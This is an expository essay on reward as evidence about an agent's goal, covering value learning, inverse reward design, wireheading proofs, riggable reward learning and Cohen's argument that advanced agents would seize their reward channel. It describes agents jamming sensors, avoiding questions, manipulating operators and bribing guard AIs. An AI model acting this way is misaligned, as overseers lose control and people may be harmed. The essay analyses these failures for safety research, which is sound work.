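Drugs are a harder case. Some users say that the drug is wonderful and that they want it, and to them the rush is not a malfunction. A commenter argued that people own or disown a motive depending on whether the thought of themselves pursuing it feels good or bad. The reply was that a person can assign one value to the drug and another to being someone who pursues it. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which user has read the signal correctly. Two people can explain the same rush differently, and we can't tell from the rush itself which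 explanation is right. The same problem would arise for an artificial agent's evidence model.

Another commenter imagined a person who loses all reward signals and receives a controller for programming new ones. That person would use existing values to write the rewards, so the rewards could no longer be the source of the values. The reply compared this to a messaging service that restores a lost database from a temporary copy, even though the database is the authoritative record in normal operation. The analogy defends the theory for ordinary human life, where people rarely write their own rewards. But an agent with access to its own reward channel might be writing its own rewards much of the time.

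One commenter offered a rival account, in which the brain is a reward maximizer that uses each reward as a clue to where more reward lies, and the conscious self developed inside it with different aims. The constitutive reading would then fit the brain, while the self could partly resist the brain's pursuit of reward, as in a hunger strike. Most of Wentworth and Lorell's evidence is the way people talk about their values, which fits this account as well as theirs. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, questions a premise that both accounts share, arguing that a theory is incomplete if it identifies values with the brain's representations of reward or expected value. Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain represents value on a single common scale by default.

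### What else can count as evidence

AI researchers had built agents with hidden goals well before the recent philosophical work. Their frameworks differ in what the agent learns from.

| Framework | What is hidden | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Value learning | Which utility function is correct | The agent's whole history of actions and observations |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | What a particular human wants | The human's actions |
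| Inverse reward design | The reward function the designer meant | The reward function the designer wrote |
| Evidentialist decision process | Basic value | Individual reward signals |

An agent does not necessarily treat reward as evidence about a goal just because its model includes a hidden true reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the designer's true reward as a random variable that the agent does not know, but the agent optimizes a proxy for that reward.

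**Value learning** is Daniel Dewey's proposal from 2011. The agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and a rule for updating it. For each action $a$, it considers every possible complete history $h$ of actions and observations, and it chooses the action that maximizes

$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

The essay *Value learners & wireheading* explains the formula with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether the customer is at home or at work. Suppose a correct delivery scores 1, both places are equally likely and checking where the customer is subtracts 0.1. If the drone scores futures by its present mixture of utility functions, either destination gets 0.5, and checking first lowers the total to 0.4. Dewey's agent instead scores each future by what it would believe in that future. It expects to know the right address after checking,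 so it gives checking first a score of 0.9.

The same essay points out that the inner sum in Dewey's formula is a single number for each history. An agent that learns its utility function this way is therefore equivalent to one that has a fixed utility function over histories from the start. The designer has to supply $P(U \mid h)$, the rule for which experiences support which utility function, and that rule determines what the agent pursues. If the rule counted a thumbs up won by flattery as proof of a good report, the agent would have no basis for correcting it.

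In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) treat a person's behavior as evidence about their goal. They define a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, but only the human knows the reward parameter $\theta$. The robot's objective is always the human's reward, so if it sees someone make coffee every morning, it learns to bring that person coffee rather than seek coffee for itself. They prove that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its belief about $\theta$.

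Their example shows why the meaning of the evidence depends on the person providing it. A human and a robot make office supplies, and $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is how much the human cares about paperclips relative to staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the human's $\theta$ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expected the human to act this way, and began with all values of $\theta$ equally likely, would conclude that $\theta$ is below 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human instead gave up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot would make 50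 of each, worth 50 to the human, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

A sensible human will therefore act differently when teaching, and a robot that treats lessons as ordinary behavior will draw somewhat wrong conclusions. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot estimated rewards better from demonstrations chosen to teach than from demonstrations that maximized reward. The robot also learned best when it expected the human to be good but imperfect. It learned nothing if it assumed the human acted randomly, and if it assumed perfection, it couldn't distinguish between the many preferences that predicted the same path.

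The game assumes that the human knows $\theta$ and sees the true state of the world. The manager in the sales example may know that accurate reports are what matter, yet be wrong about March, and the game does not allow for that kind of error. Steven Byrnes raises other doubts in *We need a field of reward function design*. He worries that algorithms compatible with this approach would be much less powerful than the brain-like AI he studies. He is also not confident that an AI that learns what one person wants at the moment, and then wants the same, would do much to reduce the risks of superintelligence.

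**Inverse reward design** treats a reward function as evidence about what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it. A robot that takes the function literally may drive into lava. A robot using inverse reward design instead treats the function as evidence about Alice's goal that she gave with a particular training environment, $\tilde M$, in mind.

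Let $w^*$ be the weights that Alice really places on features such as steps on grass, and $\tilde w$ the weights she wrote down. The central assumption is that she is likely to write a reward function to the extent that it leads to truly good behavior in training. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature counts of the behavior that $\tilde w$ produces there. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi),$$

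where $\beta$ measures how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule turns this around:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)\, d\tilde w.$$

The term $\tilde Z(w)$ covers every reward function that Alice could have written. It keeps the robot from favoring a candidate $w$ merely because $w$ scores all behavior highly.

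The training environment contains no lava, so the lava count in $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every reward function Alice might have written. The formula always multiplies the weight on lava by this zero, so the weight has no effect. The robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was before it saw her reward function, and its beliefs reflect that uncertainty.

This uncertainty makes the robot careful only if its planning rule takes account of it. Suppose the robot thinks that lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward would drive through the lava as the literal one does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have their robot draw a sample of possible reward functions and choose the path whose lowest reward across the sample is highest. In the example, the worst case for lava is −10, so the robot goes around it.

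They tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland and measured the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In a simple version, where the robot had a feature for each type of terrain, it avoided the lava that the literal robot crossed. In another version, two sensors agreed throughout training, but at test time lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. The robot could not tell which sensor Alice's reward function was meant to rely on, so it headed for a target on which both agreed. In a more realistic version, the robot had only 50-dimensional raw observations and no feature for lava, but it still mostly avoided lava. Every method did worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that labeled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the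 classifier was fairly likely to label some of the lava as the target, and the other robot because its inference used terrain the classifier had already labeled, which made it harder to work out how uncertain it should be.

A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good things it has never seen, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer about such cases. They assumed that the true reward function is a weighted sum of features, but *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of functions over which the robot can feasibly update its beliefs.

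In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer gives the robot more evidence by writing a separate reward function for each training environment. The robot combines these functions as independent observations of one true reward. This helps to the extent that the designer's mistakes differ between environments. If Alice forgets about lava every time, ten reward functions will contain no more information about it than one. The original method also assumes that errors are unsystematic, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave consistent bias to future work.

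## Does treating reward as evidence stop an agent from corrupting it?

Alice left lava out of her reward function by accident, so a robot that read the function as evidence had to allow only for honest mistakes. An agent that can access its own reward signal can also produce misleading evidence on purpose. Whether it has a reason to depends on how it expects to interpret that evidence afterwards.

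Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent designed as a target-seeker. It tries to reach states with high value under the true utility function, and it uses reward only to learn what that function is. They proved that this agent wireheads exactly when a reward maximizer would, and then found a restriction on its actions that removes its incentive to wirehead.

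### Learning a utility function from reward

The agent takes one action $a$, which leads to a state of the world $s$. A principal, such as a chess referee, looks at the state and issues an inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$, where $u^*$ is the true utility function. The agent never sees the inner reward. It sees the observed reward

$$r = d_s(\check r).$$

The delusion function $d_s$ describes the condition of the agent's reward sensor in state $s$. A working sensor passes the inner reward through unchanged, and a sensor jammed at 1 turns every inner reward into 1. This is a delusion box that affects only the reward.

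The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B$ is about what will happen: $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the sensor then shows $r$. $C$ is about what is valuable, and $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function. When the agent sees reward $r$ in state $s$, it updates by Bayes' rule:

$$C(u \mid s, r) = \begin{cases} C(u) / C(r \mid s) & \text{if } u(s) = r, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

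Here $C(r \mid s)$ is the total probability of the utility functions that give state $s$ the value $r$. The agent rules out every function that gives $s$ a different value and raises the probabilities of the rest by the same factor.

The agent values an action by how good it expects to consider the result once it has seen the reward:

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u u(s)\, C(u \mid s, r).$$

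This formula multiplies probabilities by utility, where a reward maximizer would multiply them by reward. But after the update, every utility function still in play gives the state the value $r$, so their average is also $r$:

$$\sum_u C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s) = r, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad V(a) = \sum_{s, r} B(s \mid a)\, B(r \mid s)\, r.$$

The right-hand side is expected reward. If every reward the agent might see fits at least one candidate utility function, the agent ranks every action as a reward maximizer would. It therefore behaves as an approval-seeker, even though its designers described the intended target in its objective and had it use approval as evidence.

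### Losing at chess on purpose

In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess-playing agent is unsure whether it should avoid losing or try to lose. The game can end in a neutral position or in a loss. Both candidate utility functions assign 0 to the neutral position. The true function, $u_1$, assigns −1 to a loss, while the other, $u_2$, assigns +1. The agent initially favours the true function, with a probability of 2/3 for $u_1$ and 1/3 for $u_2$.

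Suppose it loses and jams its sensor at 1. Only $u_2$ gives a loss the value 1, so the agent's belief in $u_2$ becomes

$$C(u_2 \mid \text{loss}, 1) = \frac{\tfrac13 \times 1}{\tfrac23 \times 0 + \tfrac13 \times 1} = 1.$$

The agent will then be certain that losing was the goal, so it will value the loss at 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under either function. The agent therefore loses on purpose and jams the sensor, even though it first thought a loss was probably bad.

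The agent would not be tempted to lose with a working sensor, because it would expect −1 with probability 2/3 and +1 with probability 1/3, an average of −1/3. Jamming the sensor in the neutral position would not help either, because neither of its hypotheses gives that position a 1. The agent has to lose for its fake reward to support one of them.

The problem also arises when the evidence is something other than a numerical reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers a goal from what a person does, and in one form of apprenticeship learning, it asks the person what to do. Everitt and Hutter show that both fit the same framework if $r$ stands for the person's action or advice. Either kind of agent could gain by altering its observations of the person so that the evidence pointed to an easier goal.

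### Restricting the agent to consistent actions

The chess agent's own beliefs reveal that something is wrong with the jammed sensor. When it considers losing and jamming the sensor, $B$ gives a probability of 1 to seeing a reward of 1. According to $C$, a loss deserves a reward of 1 with a probability of only 1/3. With a working sensor the two numbers would match. Everitt and Hutter call an action consistency-preserving if, for every state $s$ it might lead to and every reward $r$,

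$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s).$$

Their revised agent uses the same value formula but chooses only among such actions. They assume that at least one is always available.

To see why this works, take some utility function $u$ and let $q = u(s)$ be the one reward that would not rule it out. The agent expects to see $q$ with probability $B(q \mid s)$, and its belief in $u$ would then rise to $C(u)/C(q \mid s)$. After any other reward, its belief in $u$ would be 0. On average, then, it expects its belief in $u$ to be

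$$B(q \mid s) \times \frac{C(u)}{C(q \mid s)} = C(u).$$

The two probabilities of $q$ cancel because the restriction makes them equal. So the agent cannot expect a permitted action to shift its beliefs about value in any particular direction. The reward it then receives can still change those beliefs a great deal. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should change your belief about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not.

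Substituting this result into the value formula gives

$$V(a) = \sum_{s, u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s),$$

which no longer contains the reward. The chess agent's options now look like this.

| Action | Value without the restriction | Value with the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the neutral position, sensor working | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, sensor working | −1/3 | 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor jammed at 1 | 1 | Not permitted |

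An agent that maximized the last formula directly would learn nothing about value if $C$ never changed. If $C$ changed after each reward, the agent's goal would change too, and it would resist learning for the same reason a current-RF agent with foresight does. The restricted agent avoids this conflict because its value formula refers to what it will believe after the reward arrives.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations in the world with one of four sensor conditions. The sensor could work normally, reverse the sign of the reward, or be stuck at −3 or +3, the lowest and highest rewards. There were ten candidate utility functions, and the agent could go directly to any state. A reward maximizer always chose a state with the sensor stuck at +3. The restricted agent chose among the permitted states, which under most settings were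 only those with a working sensor. The simulation confirms that the algebra works in code. But Everitt and Hutter built $B$ from a correct description of what each sensor condition does to the reward, so they did not test whether an agent could learn that for itself.

### Conditions and loopholes

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences to future work. It also assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensor works. They suggest finding a few states in which the sensor certainly works, perhaps through supervised trial runs, and choosing $C$ to match $B$ there. For each possible reward, such a state gives an equation setting the probability of seeing that reward equal to the total probability of the utility functions that would give it. The simulation had seven possible rewards and ten unknown probabilities, so it needed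 at least two states, and two well-chosen ones were enough. It is unclear how closely $B$ and $C$ must agree in practice. Taken literally, the restriction forbids an action over any mismatch, and a learned model's predictions will rarely match exactly.

The restriction also permits some delusions. In the neutral position both candidates predict a reward of 0, so the agent may jam the sensor at 0 or reverse its sign without breaking the rule. Everitt and Hutter's definition forbids doing the same after a loss, although they say it is allowed. A reversed sensor would show +1 after a loss with probability 2/3, whereas $C$ gives that reward a probability of 1/3. If the agent had started with equal confidence in $u_1$ and $u_2$, the rule would allow the reversed sensor after a loss, and the agent would then learn the opposite of the truth. It would have no motive to reverse the sensor, but the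 rule wouldn't stop it from doing so by accident or stop someone else from tampering with the sensor.

Another loophole opens if the candidate utility functions include "a state's value equals the sensor's reading". This function fits every reward, whether or not the sensor works, so no reward could be evidence against it. An agent that came to believe it would want to tamper with the sensor as an end in itself. To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter either allow only utility functions that ignore the state of the sensor, or hope that the others start with too little probability to matter.

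Later work uses a related idea but does not solve the problem of specifying the candidates. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes the 2016 agents as using hand-specified utility functions. In its own method, a practical reinforcement learner chooses actions that serve its current objective without changing what it optimizes.

### The mistake is in the evidence model

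The wireheading chess agent knows that the sensor is jammed. It must predict that jamming the sensor will make it show 1, or it would have no reason to jam it. But it then updates its beliefs about value as if a working sensor had produced the 1.

An agent that used what it knew would discount the 1, as an assistant discounts approval from a judge it knows was flattered. Its belief in $u_2$ would stay where it was:

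$$P(u_2 \mid \text{loss}, \text{jammed}, 1) = \frac{\tfrac13 \times 1}{\tfrac23 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times 1} = \tfrac13.$$

Losing is then worth −1/3 with or without the jammed sensor, and the agent prefers the neutral position. Its actions need no restriction because, with a correct evidence model, Bayes' rule guarantees that no action can shift the agent's expected beliefs about value, and the reward drops out of the value formula as before. The agent could also correctly interpret a reversed sensor by reading +1 as −1.

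The safety of an evidentialist agent depends on how well it understands the causes of its reward. De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational evidentialist would not wirehead, because it would be deliberately misleading itself about its own target. It would discount manufactured reward as misleading evidence, just as people discount an optical illusion once they know what causes it. This argument holds for an agent that models the corruption. But the value reinforcement learner wireheads, even though it also treats reward as evidence and follows Bayes' rule.

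Everitt and Hutter considered giving their agent a model of how each state of the sensor distorts the reward. They thought this would probably solve the wireheading problem directly, but feared that the model would be too hard to specify in most settings. A designer would have to recognize every form of tampering in the agent's internal description of the world, which may be unreadable in a neural network. The restriction on actions avoids this difficulty because it requires only that designers can query the agent's beliefs for probabilities and know of a few situations in which the sensor works.

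The agent might learn the model instead, but not from reward alone. Everitt and Hutter (2018) point out in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* that a good situation and a bad one with a corrupted signal can produce the same reward. They suggest decoupled feedback, which the agent can check against other evidence.

### Steering the answer to a question

An agent may be able to manipulate more than a sensor. If it learns its goal by asking people, it can choose whom to ask, when to ask and whether to ask at all. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) imagines an agent that gives equal probability to two values, baking cakes and killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it has worked out that people will answer "cake" if it asks which is right. After asking, it would value only cake and would bake one,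 for a value of 1. It therefore avoids asking, because it can then remain evenly divided and cause three deaths, for a value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

Armstrong proposed that no action should be allowed to change the agent's expected belief about which utility function is correct, a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. Everitt and Hutter based their proof on a version of it. The condition follows the rule for ordinary beliefs that someone who knows what they will believe tomorrow should believe it today. An agent that met the condition and foresaw the answer "cake" would already value cake, so it would gain nothing by staying silent.

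*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general theory of agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. The paper defines a learning process as a rule $\rho$ that takes the complete history $h$ of the agent's actions and observations and gives a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ to each reward function $R$. The agent also starts with a probability distribution $\xi$ over the environments $\mu$ it might be in.

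The process is unriggable if the agent cannot change the average reward function that it expects to learn. Formally, from any point onward, the sum

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise the process is riggable.

The process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on the environment, and the agent merely finds out which environment it is in. Formally, there must be a fixed rule $\eta$, linking environments to reward functions, such that

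$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi).$$

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. The same learning rule can fall into any of three classes, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Can the child steer the expected answer? | Classification |
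|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | No | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently | No | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Yes, by choosing whom to ask | Riggable |

If the parents' answers are independent, asking either one gives an even chance of each career, so the child cannot favor one in advance. But no fact settles which career is right before the child asks. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, then banking is certainly correct when the child asks the mother, and medicine is when the child asks the father. A fixed rule linking environments to reward functions would have to give both answers for the same environment.

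Their main theorem states that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, that predicts the same observations and has the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes therefore lead to the same optimal behavior.

The matching process may be strange, however. For the independent parents, it rewards the child by $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ when both would say banker, where $R_B$ and $R_D$ are the banker and doctor reward functions. If both would say doctor, the two functions swap places, and if the parents would disagree, each function gets half the weight. If the mother says banker, the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the two cases average to exactly $R_B$, as they should. But neither parent meant to recommend $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12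 R_D$, so the theorem does not show that an unriggable process learns what anyone intended.

### Agents that avoid or stage their lessons

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a grid version of the example. Money lies one step north of the agent and is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope one step south is worth 1 to a doctor. The father stands one step west and the mother two steps east, and every step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that has asked nobody gives each career a probability of one half. A second, counterfactual agent takes the correct career to be whatever the mother would say if it walked straight to her. The scores in the table use that standard for both agents.

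| What the agent knows about the parents | What the standard agent does | Its score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother would say banker, the father doctor | Visits the mother, then returns for the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 2.45 | 5.0 |

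When both parents would say doctor, the standard agent knows what it would hear. But its learning rule counts only answers it has received, so it can keep valuing the money at half of 10 by not asking. When the mother would say banker, the agent knows that too, yet it makes the trip to get her answer, even though going straight to the money would have been better by either reward function.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabeled so that the agent's best policy is certain to do worse than another policy by every reward function it might learn. For example, if asking the mother carried a penalty of 1 for bankers and doctors alike, the child who knew the answers would still ask her, because the child would get 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker, compared with 1 as a doctor.

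*Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a short post by Armstrong, gives a more everyday example. A bot earns reward for admitting authorized users to the private part of a forum, and it checks authorization by asking for a password. If the bot can send any message it likes, its best plan is to tell everyone the password and then let them in. Knowing the password was reasonable evidence of authorization until the bot's message made it useless. One reader replied that knowing the password was a poor measure of authorization, but that is true only after the bot has given the password away.

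### Conserving expected beliefs is not enough

An agent can reverse everything it learns without changing its expected beliefs. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions so that it wants the other side to win. Either way, it has an even chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

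Armstrong compared this theory with Everitt and Hutter's in a post, and one reader likened unriggability to a zero average treatment effect. A drug that helps half of its patients and harms the other half equally also has no average effect. Armstrong's 2016 post *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough* lists some worse possibilities. An AI that learns from people's answers could build a robot that rewires people to answer at random, or one that works out what they would have said and rewires them to say the opposite. If the AI initially thought both answers equally likely, neither robot would change the AI's expected beliefs.

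Armstrong's 2015 paper had already proposed a stricter condition, that expected beliefs must stay the same given any fact about the world. This excludes the chess swap, because once the coin has landed heads, the swap changes which side the agent wants to win. Uninfluenceability also excludes it, because it requires that the correct reward function not depend on the agent's choice.

A counterfactual like the one in the harmless-policy design can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a reward function written in an envelope. An agent told to maximize what someone wrote there an hour ago cannot affect its goal. An agent told to maximize what the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own reward function. If the instruction refers to what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent can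 still write a note, but the note is not evidence about its goal.

An uninfluenceable process is less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers of an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal in advance. They must also specify what people's behavior indicates about what is valuable. In a follow-up post, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong argues that preferences are not simply facts about the universe, so an AI needs bridging assumptions to learn them from what people do. If those assumptions are bad, an uninfluenceable process can preserve a mistake that the agent did not cause, as the frozen copy of the sales manager's judgment can.

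## Can feedback ever show an agent which of the two goals was meant?

Everitt and Hutter had to rule out in advance the hypothesis that a state's value equals the sensor's reading, because no reward could be evidence against it. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would take this kind of hypothesis seriously and act on it. When people send a large reward because something about the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them. It would then try to control the reward.

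### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the camera's image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box sets aside the usual worry that designers have measured the wrong thing.

Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The agent can form a distal hypothesis, that its reward is the number on the box, or a proximal hypothesis, that its reward is the number the camera records. These numbers have always been equal, so both hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced. But an agent that believes the distal hypothesis will try to improve the world, while one that believes the proximal hypothesis will try to control what is in front of the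 camera.

The agent could test the two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The reward will match the paper, so Cohen's agent drops the distal hypothesis. Its best long-term plan is then to make sure the camera always sees a 1 and nobody can ever interfere, which could take energy that people need for growing food. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter write that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of such an agent.

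The paper test shows what determines the signal, which is all a reward maximizer needs to know. A target-seeker could instead conclude that the box matters and that paper in front of the camera corrupts the signal. This hypothesis predicts exactly the same rewards as the hypothesis that the camera's number matters, which is why Cohen and colleagues say that their agent can never separate the message from what it refers to.

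The agent's behavior then depends on its initial probabilities. Suppose honest work is worth 0.8 under either hypothesis, while covering the camera with a 1 is worth 1 if the camera's number matters and 0 if the box matters. The agent covers the camera if it starts out more than 80% confident that the camera's number matters, and no reward it receives will change that probability.

### What the argument assumes

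Cohen's conclusion depends on six assumptions, and designers would need to break only one of them to avoid it.

The agent must be at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, and has to work out quickly what scores points. The main objection is that training may produce agents that never think about reward. Evolution, for example, selected people for reproductive success, but few people aim at it. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and responds only to what has happened, so it has not adapted people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could also test policies in situations that have never occurred. Cohen accepts that an agent might do a narrow task well without reasoning about reward, but doubts that one could earn far more reward than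 any person without trying to.

The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty and understand the value of information. This assumption can fail, since Cohen has designed an agent that doesn't plan this way. It considers many models of the world that fit its experience and judges each plan by the worst outcome any model predicts. A radically new plan, such as seizing the camera, looks bad because at least one model predicts that it will go badly. When every option looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act for it. Cohen still expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce rational planners unless someone deliberately builds something else.

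Another assumption is that the agent does not initially consider the distal hypothesis far more plausible than the proximal one. Cohen concedes that a chess program probably would, because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a theory about a planet with a computer that evaluates chess games. But an agent that works in the real world already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras, and the proximal hypothesis adds little to that model.

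One of the podcast's hosts suggested holding up the paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. The agent would have to receive that message somehow, perhaps through a button press. The proximal hypothesis could then become "the reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button". This makes the proximal hypothesis more complicated but leaves the distal one unchanged. Cohen thinks that enough such complications might make the agent ignore the proximal hypothesis, and would like people to investigate. This seems to be the weakest point in the argument, because it depends on which hypotheses are simple for a trained system, and we can't learn that from a thought experiment.

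Experiments must also be cheap relative to what the agent could gain. Let $p$ be the probability of the proximal hypothesis, $\bar r$ the average reward from honest work, $N$ the number of future rewards the agent cares about and $c$ the cost of the test. If taking control costs nothing else, the test is worthwhile when

$$p\,N\,(1 - \bar r) > c.$$

With $p = 0.01$, $\bar r = 0.9$ and $c = 1$, the test is worthwhile only if the agent cares about more than 1,000 future rewards. An agent that cares about only the next five could gain at most 0.005 from the test, so it would not run it. The argument does not apply to myopic agents like this, though they are also less useful for long projects.

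The agent can take control only if its actions give it some way to do so. Cohen proposes to prevent this by sealing the agent in a room with a human operator. The agent can only display text, and it cares only about rewards it gets before the operator leaves. It might still manipulate the operator into giving it high rewards, but it would gain nothing from influencing what the operator does outside. However, the agent can help the world only through what the operator learns.

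Finally, a more capable agent must be able to beat the people who try to stop it. The hosts asked whether other AI agents could guard against it. Cohen answered that the guards would also want to control their own rewards, so a very advanced agent could offer them maximal reward forever in exchange for not interfering. But that offer works only on guards that seek reward, and a guard for which one of the earlier assumptions failed might refuse it.

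The ambiguity remains if the agent learns from human behavior instead of reward. An agent that watches recordings of people could conclude that they acted to bring about good things, or to get humanlike actions recorded on its machine. Cohen thinks an agent may find the second reading less plausible than the corresponding reading of reward.

### An impossibility theorem

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a related limit that applies to every agent, however it reasons. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

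$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ can change the reward in any way. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the truth from the start. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where the true reward of each state is $1 - \dot R(s)$ and the corruption function first reverses that change, so that $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x)$. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and therefore behaves the same way in both. Over $t$ steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$. If the best and worst possible totals in the original world are $M$ and $m$, the agent's regrets in the two worlds add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them must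 be $(M - m)/2$ or more.

A cleaning robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it maximum reward. It might suspect that this reward is false and bake cakes instead. But the reward for cakes could be the false one, and the robot has observed nothing that favors either possibility.

Unsurprisingly, an agent can learn nothing when any corruption is possible, so Everitt and colleagues made the problem much easier. They let the agent move freely and stay wherever it liked, made high rewards common, and limited how many states could be corrupt. They considered an agent that uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward. Even with two corrupt states, its average regret per step can approach $1 - 1/n$ in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. If 100 states might be corrupt, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

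After exploring, this agent settles on whichever state looks best on its evidence. But the same observations could come from a world where that state is the worst and one that looked worst is the best. The theorem doesn't establish how often such unlucky worlds occur, but it does mean that a target-seeker can fail as badly as a reward maximizer. An agent can protect itself somewhat by choosing at random among the many states with high observed reward. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and the easy conditions still hold, the average regret of an agent that chooses this way is at most about 0.06.

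### Feedback about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If standing in the shower corrupts a robot's reward sensor, every reward it receives there passes through the corrupted sensor. Decoupled feedback avoids this problem by letting the agent learn about a state while it is somewhere else. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot could ask a person whether it should stand in the shower.

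Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, each worth 0 or 1, where the agent knows that at most one state corrupts what it observes there.

| Kind of feedback | Observed in state 1 | Observed in state 2 | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | The states are worth 0 and 1 | The states are worth 0 and 1 | (0, 1) |

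With decoupled feedback, any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. More generally, suppose at most $q$ states are corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. In the latter case, the correct observations outnumber the false ones. The average regret of an agent that treats reward as evidence then falls to zero over time.

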